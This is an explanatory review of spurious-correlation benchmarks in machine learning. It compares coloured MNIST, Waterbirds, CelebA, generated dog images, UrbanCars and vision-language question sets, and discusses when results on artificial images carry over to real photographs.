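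A good score also doesn't show what kind of invariance a method has learned. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that methods that make the distribution of the network's outputs for each label the same in every environment could in principle solve coloured MNIST just as well as IRM. They would work because the mix of digits doesn't change between environments. If one environment contained mostly 1s and another mostly 4s, the outputs for low digits could legitimately differ, and forcing them to match could do harm. IRM allows such differences, but the standard benchmark doesn't test this.

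Failure is easier to interpret, at least for methods that are supposed to learn from environments. If such a method still relies on colour with unlimited training digits, a single spurious cue and settings chosen on the test environment, there is little reason to expect it to cope with several unknown cues. Success is more convincing if the method also works with 10% label noise, a second cue and a changing mix of digits, using a selection rule fixed in advance. Researchers should report loss alongside accuracy, because a network can become more dependent on colour without changing any of its answers, as in the two-bit example.

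## Do results on artificial images carry over to real ones?

Artificial images can show how a network comes to rely on a cue, and some of these mechanisms also appear in networks trained on photographs. But the training method that does best on artificial images is often not the best for photographs. One reason is that coloured MNIST and similar datasets are built on assumptions that often don't hold for photographs.

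| Typical artificial set | Photographs |
|---|---|
| There is one cue, and the researcher knows it | There are several cues, some of them unknown |
| The cue can change while the object stays the same | Changing the cue often changes the object too |
| The cue is easier to learn than the core feature | The cue may be just as hard to learn |
| The core feature determines the label, apart from deliberate noise | Objects are partly hidden, and some labels are wrong |
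| The correlation disappears or reverses in the test | The correlation may only weaken, while other things change as well |

Some artificial sets drop one of these assumptions. Multi-Color MNIST, for example, has two cues. Research on training methods often keeps the fourth assumption. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) takes as a standard case training data in which the core feature predicts every label and the cue predicts most of them.

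*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes correlation shift from diversity shift. In diversity shift, the test images come from a region of possible inputs that the training set did not cover. Coloured MNIST has only correlation shift, since red and green versions of every digit occur in training. Photographs from a new hospital or camera can have both.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, so it falls between an artificial dataset and a collection of photographs. According to *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the sizes of the training set (4,795 images) and of its largest and smallest groups. The other two numbers in this table follow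 from the 95% rule.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird | 3,498 | about 184 |
| Water bird | 56 | about 1,057 |

As in the example of cows and camels, the background usually predicts the class, and a rule based on it is right 95% of the time. But land birds make up 77% of the set, so a land background is a more reliable clue than a water background. Of the birds on land, 98% are land birds, while only 85% of the birds on water are water birds. A network that misclassifies water birds on land may therefore be relying on the background or favouring the more common class.

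*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon et al., 2023) cites earlier work in which balancing the classes removed most of the difficulty of Waterbirds and CelebA. It also notes that group DRO already reaches a worst-group accuracy of 90.5%, which leaves little room for better methods to show an advantage.

Nobody set the correlation between sex and blond hair in CelebA by hand. Of the 162,770 training photographs, only 1,387 show blond men, while 71,629, the largest group, show women who are not blond. A rule that called every woman blond would therefore be wrong about most women. Sex is useful mainly for ruling out blond hair in men, so its effect is less symmetrical than that of colour in coloured MNIST. Researchers also cannot change a person's sex without changing other parts of the photograph.

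Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because its two gender labels, which outside annotators assigned, reinforce views that could harm people who don't fit the labels. Researchers still use it. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), for example, tests a new method on coloured MNIST, where the cue is in the object itself; Waterbirds, where it is in the background; and CelebA, where it is among the real attributes of a person.

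### Generated photographs of dogs

Lynch and colleagues wanted realistic images with a correlation they could control. They used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to produce 152,064 images of four dog breeds in six kinds of place. They then used a second program to caption the images and discarded any whose caption lacked the important words, such as "dog".

In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual background in training. Bulldogs, for instance, appear in the desert in 97% of their images in one training environment and 87% in the other. Their remaining images show them on a beach, a background all four breeds share. In the test, every bulldog stands on dirt, which was the usual background for Labradors in training.

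In the many-to-many version, each pair of breeds shares two backgrounds. In the training images, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on dirt or in the jungle, while Labradors and corgis appear in snow or on a beach, so the background narrows the answer to two breeds. The pairs swap backgrounds in the test, so both versions test unseen combinations of breed and background as well as a changed correlation.

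The table shows test accuracies for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The CORAL method penalises differences between environments in the averages and covariances of the network's features. The last column covers all six versions of the task, including two of medium difficulty.

| Method | One-to-one, easy | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, easy | Many-to-many, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
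| Ordinary training (ERM) | 72.2% | 65.7% | 72.5% | 47.0% | 63.1% |
| Group DRO | 68.7% | 60.9% | 74.8% | 52.8% | 63.5% |
| IRM | 71.3% | 63.8% | 73.3% | 44.5% | 60.6% |
| CORAL | 83.9% | 72.2% | 79.9% | 56.5% | 70.8% |

A network that used only the background would score 0% on these four tests, so even ordinary training taught the networks a good deal about dogs. IRM did slightly worse than ordinary training on average here, which is more surprising because it did far better on the 2019 coloured MNIST.

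In both tasks, the strength of the correlation differs by ten points between environments. But Lynch and colleagues did not flip any labels, so the breed predicts the training labels at least as well as the background does. Ordinary training therefore already encourages the model to use the breed. Ahuja and colleagues found that IRM had no advantage under this condition on their versions of coloured MNIST. This condition explains the dog results better than the difference in realism between the datasets does.

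The difficulty levels need some caution because Lynch and colleagues chose the combinations of breeds and backgrounds by how badly ordinary training did on them, and do not explain why some are harder. Ordinary training therefore scores poorly partly by design. The researchers also controlled only what they wrote in the prompt, so if Stable Diffusion tends to draw corgis from a particular angle, the dataset contains a cue that nobody recorded.

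### Two cues at once

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for testing what happens when training images contain two spurious cues. Each image combines a car, a background and a second object beside the car, all taken from real photographs. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. City cars usually appear in places like alleys and next to objects like fire hydrants, and country cars on forest roads and next to animals such as cows. The background and the second object each match the label in 95% of the training images, independently of each other.

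| Background | Second object | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 90.25% |
| Unusual | Usual | 4.75% |
| Usual | Unusual | 4.75% |
| Unusual | Unusual | 0.25% |

Li and colleagues found that methods designed to reduce reliance on one cue often increased reliance on another. This may be because a network can switch from relying on the background to relying on the object without losing any training accuracy. When the two cues agree, they are right 99.7% of the time, and when they disagree, each is right half the time. The best rule based on both cues is therefore right in 90.25% + 4.75% = 95% of the images, the same as a rule based on either one alone.

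The same thing happened on Multi-Color MNIST, where LfF switched a network from relying on the left colour to relying on the right colour. In this case, a finding from coloured digits carried over to images made from photographs.

Worst-group accuracy can miss such a switch, because the worst group is usually the one in which both cues are unusual. Li and colleagues therefore measure how much accuracy falls when only the background is unusual, when only the object is, and when both are.

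They also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of all objects. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every validation image, the ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, and the average rise over all the models they tested was 26.7 points.

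Like the grey patch in Decoy MNIST, the watermark is a simple mark unrelated to the object. Larger models and models trained on more data relied on it less, but all of them still relied on it to some extent. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points even for CLIP, which was trained on images and captions from the web. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in web-scale training data.

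The drop in accuracy over all classes in this experiment is harder to interpret. The watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but it raised the average probability the model gave to "carton" by only 7.6 points. Most of the lost accuracy must have another cause, such as the watermark covering part of the object. A larger gain on watermarked cartons can also come with a smaller drop over all classes. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, a remedy for reliance on texture, gained 52 points on watermarked cartons, compared with 40 for the original model, but its accuracy over all classes fell by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7.

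### Do the same methods win?

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image sets. Four were simple: 3D Shapes, dSprites, MPI3D and SmallNORB, which shows toys from different angles. The other two were Camelyon17, which has tissue slides from several hospitals, and iWildCam, which has camera-trap photographs of animals.

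For each dataset, they chose one factor as the label and another as the cue. To create a spurious correlation, they trained on all the images in which the two went together plus a limited number in which they did not, and tested on images with every combination equally common. In other experiments, some values of the cue were rare or missing in training.

Their results differ between the simple and the realistic sets.

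- Pretraining on ImageNet worked best on the simple sets. On Camelyon17 it did worse than altering the training images or using an adversarial method, and on iWildCam it did worse than a change of architecture.
- Colour jitter, which randomly changes the colours of training images, was essential on 3D Shapes and MPI3D but harmful on Camelyon17.
- With a spurious correlation, the best method on average was to train a second network that redraws each image with a different value of the cue.
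- IRM and similar methods brought limited gains, and were rarely much better than simple alterations of the images.

The result for colour jitter makes sense given what it changes. On 3D Shapes, colour can vary without affecting shape, so randomising it breaks a spurious link between the two. In stained tissue, however, colour may carry information about the cells. Wiles and colleagues conclude that altering images helps when the changes resemble how the cue really varies. This rule held on both the simple and the realistic datasets, but the ranking of methods differed between them.

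Rankings of methods can differ even within one artificial dataset. When the task in dSprites was to predict colour instead of shape, and some shapes were missing from training, every method generalised perfectly.

Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 real data sets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. They distinguish spurious correlations from three other problems: rare values of an attribute, rare classes, and attribute values that never occur in training. By their measurements, only four of the 12 data sets contain a spurious correlation, and three of those four also have another of these problems. Existing methods improved results for only some of these problems. They also found that raising worst-group accuracy can lower other important measures, such as the precision of the worst class (the share of predictions of that class that are correct).

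Bell and colleagues used these published results to check whether the same methods do well on different benchmarks. Across methods, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only mildly correlated with that on CelebA, and negatively correlated with that on NICO++, a set of photographs sorted by context. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

That reversal may have occurred because last-layer retraining on balanced data needs images from every group, and Yang and colleagues report that some combinations of class and context in NICO++ have no training images.

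To find out which benchmarks measure the same thing, Bell and colleagues compare an ordinary model with one trained on reweighted data, in which every group counts equally. Their statistic is

*K* = log [*P*(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / *P*(worst-group labels | ordinary model)].

A high *K* means that the spurious correlation accounts for much of the task's difficulty. They then set three requirements for a benchmark: ordinary training must do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different scores, and the benchmark must agree most with others that have a similar *K*. The table shows some of their measurements, with standard deviations in percentage points in the last two columns.

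| Benchmark | *K* | Spread between groups, ordinary training | Spread between methods, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| ImageNetBG (objects on changed backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

Coloured MNIST can be a poor guide for choosing a method, even though it separates both groups and methods better than the sets of photographs here. Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new data set should take the best method from the benchmark with the closest *K*. For MetaShift this benchmark is coloured MNIST, where a method called LISA came first with 71.09% and simple resampling scored 70.99%. Following the suggestion would therefore mean choosing LISA for MetaShift, where it reached 72.3% and resampling reached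 80.0%.

The recipe did better elsewhere, giving the best or joint best result on five of the eight data sets tested, but most of those gains were small. Even a method that helps on several data sets can help much more on some than on others. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that its method beat ordinary training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA, but only 6.6 on coloured MNIST.

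Rankings of methods also differ between sets of photographs, so the gap between artificial and real images explains only part of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues suggest grouping datasets by the kind of change instead. They put coloured MNIST with Waterbirds and CelebA because all three have simple cues whose correlation with the label changes strongly. Methods that use group labels or compare simple statistics suit such changes, but may not suit subtler ones, such as those in DomainBed's photographs. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) also cites work from 2020 in which robustness to synthetic changes did not guarantee robustness to natural ones.

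Dharmasiri and colleagues found a similar limit for methods that look for conflicting examples without cue labels. One method ranks training images by their distance from the centre of their class in a pretrained network's representation. It picked out conflicting images well on coloured MNIST and to some extent on Waterbirds. On a version of UrbanCars in which the second object is the cue, its average precision was 5.2%, compared with 5.0% for a random order. Rankings based instead on a trained network's errors or uncertainty were much better than chance on all five data sets shown in the paper, including UrbanCars.

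### Real benchmarks that cannot expose a shortcut

A benchmark of real photographs is not automatically a better test. Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of the training images, as with the cows and camels. A classifier that uses only the background is right on 95% of these images, while one that uses only the animal is right 85% of the time because some animals are partly hidden.

| Aligned images in the test | Background classifier | Animal classifier |
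|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 95% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% |
| 5% | 5% | 85% |

If the share of aligned images falls only to 90%, the background classifier is still more accurate than one that uses the core feature. Classifiers that rely more on the background then do better both on images like the training set and on the new ones, so the two accuracies rise together. Relying on the background lowers accuracy on the new images only when the share falls below 85%, the accuracy of the core feature.

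Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many widely used natural benchmarks do not test whether a method has removed a spurious correlation, because accuracy inside and outside the training distribution rises together on them. Coloured MNIST is a more valid test of this, since a network that relies more on colour does better on the training data and much worse on the test data.

Coloured MNIST can lose this property too. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a fourth environment to the usual three and holds out each in turn for testing. When colour usually indicated the right label in the added environment, methods still failed badly on the environment where that relationship was reversed. Accuracies were much more alike when the added environment was also reversed.

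The counting rule for the 2019 task explains this. With the reversed environment hidden and the others equal in size, if colour predicts the label correctly in 70% of the extra environment's images, it does so in 80% of the pooled training images, compared with 75% for the digit. If colour is correct in only 20% of the extra environment's images, the pooled figure is 63%, and the digit is the better rule even for ordinary training.

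ImageNetBG is a real example of a test with little power, because an ordinary network's accuracy varies so little between groups that there is hardly a worst group to improve. Weak tests, along with the problem of model selection, may also partly explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method clearly beat ordinary training on DomainBed.

If correlations in the real world usually weaken only a little, a classifier that uses the background may be more accurate than one that ignores it, and tests that fully reverse the correlation exaggerate the danger. Average accuracy would then be a fair measure for many uses, but it would still hide failures on rare groups, such as cows at the beach. Those failures matter if the rare group is, say, patients with an unusual combination of symptoms.

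### Questions about real pictures

The benchmarks described so far train a network on a data set with a known correlation. Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, learn from web-scale collections in which nobody knows all the correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* therefore starts from the models' mistakes and looks for the correlations behind them.

1. The researchers collected 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, out of 55,911 questions in four existing benchmarks.
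2. GPT-4o judged that a misleading cue could explain 1,717 of the errors, and human reviewers agreed for 194.
3. An image generator drew ten pictures with the cue and ten without it for each question. In one example, an umbrella suggests rain although the sun is shining.
4. The researchers kept a question only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

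This left 124 questions about real pictures. Each question has a different cue and ten generated pictures that contain that cue. The table compares some of the 15 models on these pictures and on randomly chosen questions from the same sources.

| Model | Real pictures with a misleading cue | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
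| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL 7B | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the real pictures. Two open models shared the highest score, 37.9%, and the best closed model scored 37.1%. GPT-4o's low score is expected because the researchers chose examples that it got wrong. The other models' scores are more informative, since scoring below chance means that they tended to choose wrong answers systematically. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current ones.

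When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering, its accuracy on the real pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only two points.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-VL 7B on some of the cues and tested it on real pictures with other cues. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 45.6% after training on real pictures, and to 78.4% after training on generated ones. The artificial images clearly improved results on real ones, but there were ten times as many of them as real training pictures, and the test covered only about 25 cues.

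The model's performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%. The researchers take this as a sign that models get part of their usual accuracy from shortcuts. But every image used for fine-tuning contained a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, so the model may have learned to avoid the most obvious answer. That would improve its accuracy when it meets new misleading cues and reduce it on other questions. Fine-tuning on an equal mix of helpful and misleading cues would distinguish between the two explanations.

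It is also uncertain how many of these errors come from correlations in the training data. In 37% of cases, the model attended to the most prominent object in the picture instead of the one in question, which could happen without any correlation between the prominent object and the wrong answer.

### Diagnosing rather than ranking

Artificial benchmarks are best defended as a way to find out why models fail, even if they are poor at predicting which method will work best on real images. *Measuring What Matters*, which builds benchmarks for concept bottleneck models, says its purpose is to diagnose models rather than rank them. Researchers who change one factor at a time can trace a failure to its cause, and should expect the same failure in any real task that shares that cause.

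One of its tasks is to check whether a completed Sudoku is valid. The model predicts whether each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks is correct, and the board is valid only if all of them are. If each prediction has an independent error rate of ε, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − ε)²⁷.

The chance of at least one error on a board is 24% for ε = 1% and 56% for ε = 3%. In the experiment, blurring the images made each prediction only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one error rose from a quarter to more than half. The same should happen when a model checks official forms with many required entries, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on Sudoku. The accuracies may not carry over, and the paper warns that they may be too optimistic for real tasks.

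The paper also tests one diagnosis on real data. In the artificial tasks, when another program had labelled the concepts, correcting a model's predicted concepts usually made it less accurate, because the model had relied on extra information leaking through its predictions. Correcting the concepts also reduced accuracy on two real data sets.

Müller and Berens's results also fit this defence, since rebalancing reduced reliance on the cue in digits, X-rays and eye scans. But it is hard to know in advance whether a real task shares the mechanism. Wiles and colleagues found no way to choose the best method from the data set alone, and calculating *K* requires labels for the cue.

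Researchers can check some mechanisms by setting the correlation in real images. *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022) does this with the tissue slides of Camelyon17 and with satellite images, as well as with an artificial set based on dSprites. The researchers selected which images to keep so that the correlation between the label and the source of the image was 0, 0.5 or 1. On the real images, networks trained with labels lost accuracy as the correlation grew, while networks trained without labels were less sensitive to it. At a correlation of 0.5 on the tissue slides, an autoencoder had an accuracy of 80.4% under the shift and a supervised network 81.5%, but the supervised network scored about twice as high on the measure of sensitivity.

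Another compromise is to use a physical apparatus, where the measurements contain real noise but researchers can still choose which setting to change. The light tunnel in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) sends light through polarising filters, and researchers know how its settings affect the measurements. The paper uses it to test methods that try to recover the underlying causes of what a sensor or camera records, on the premise that a general method of this kind should work on a real system this simple. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) uses the same kind of apparatus to test prediction, with two training environments and one test environment, as in the 2019 coloured MNIST.
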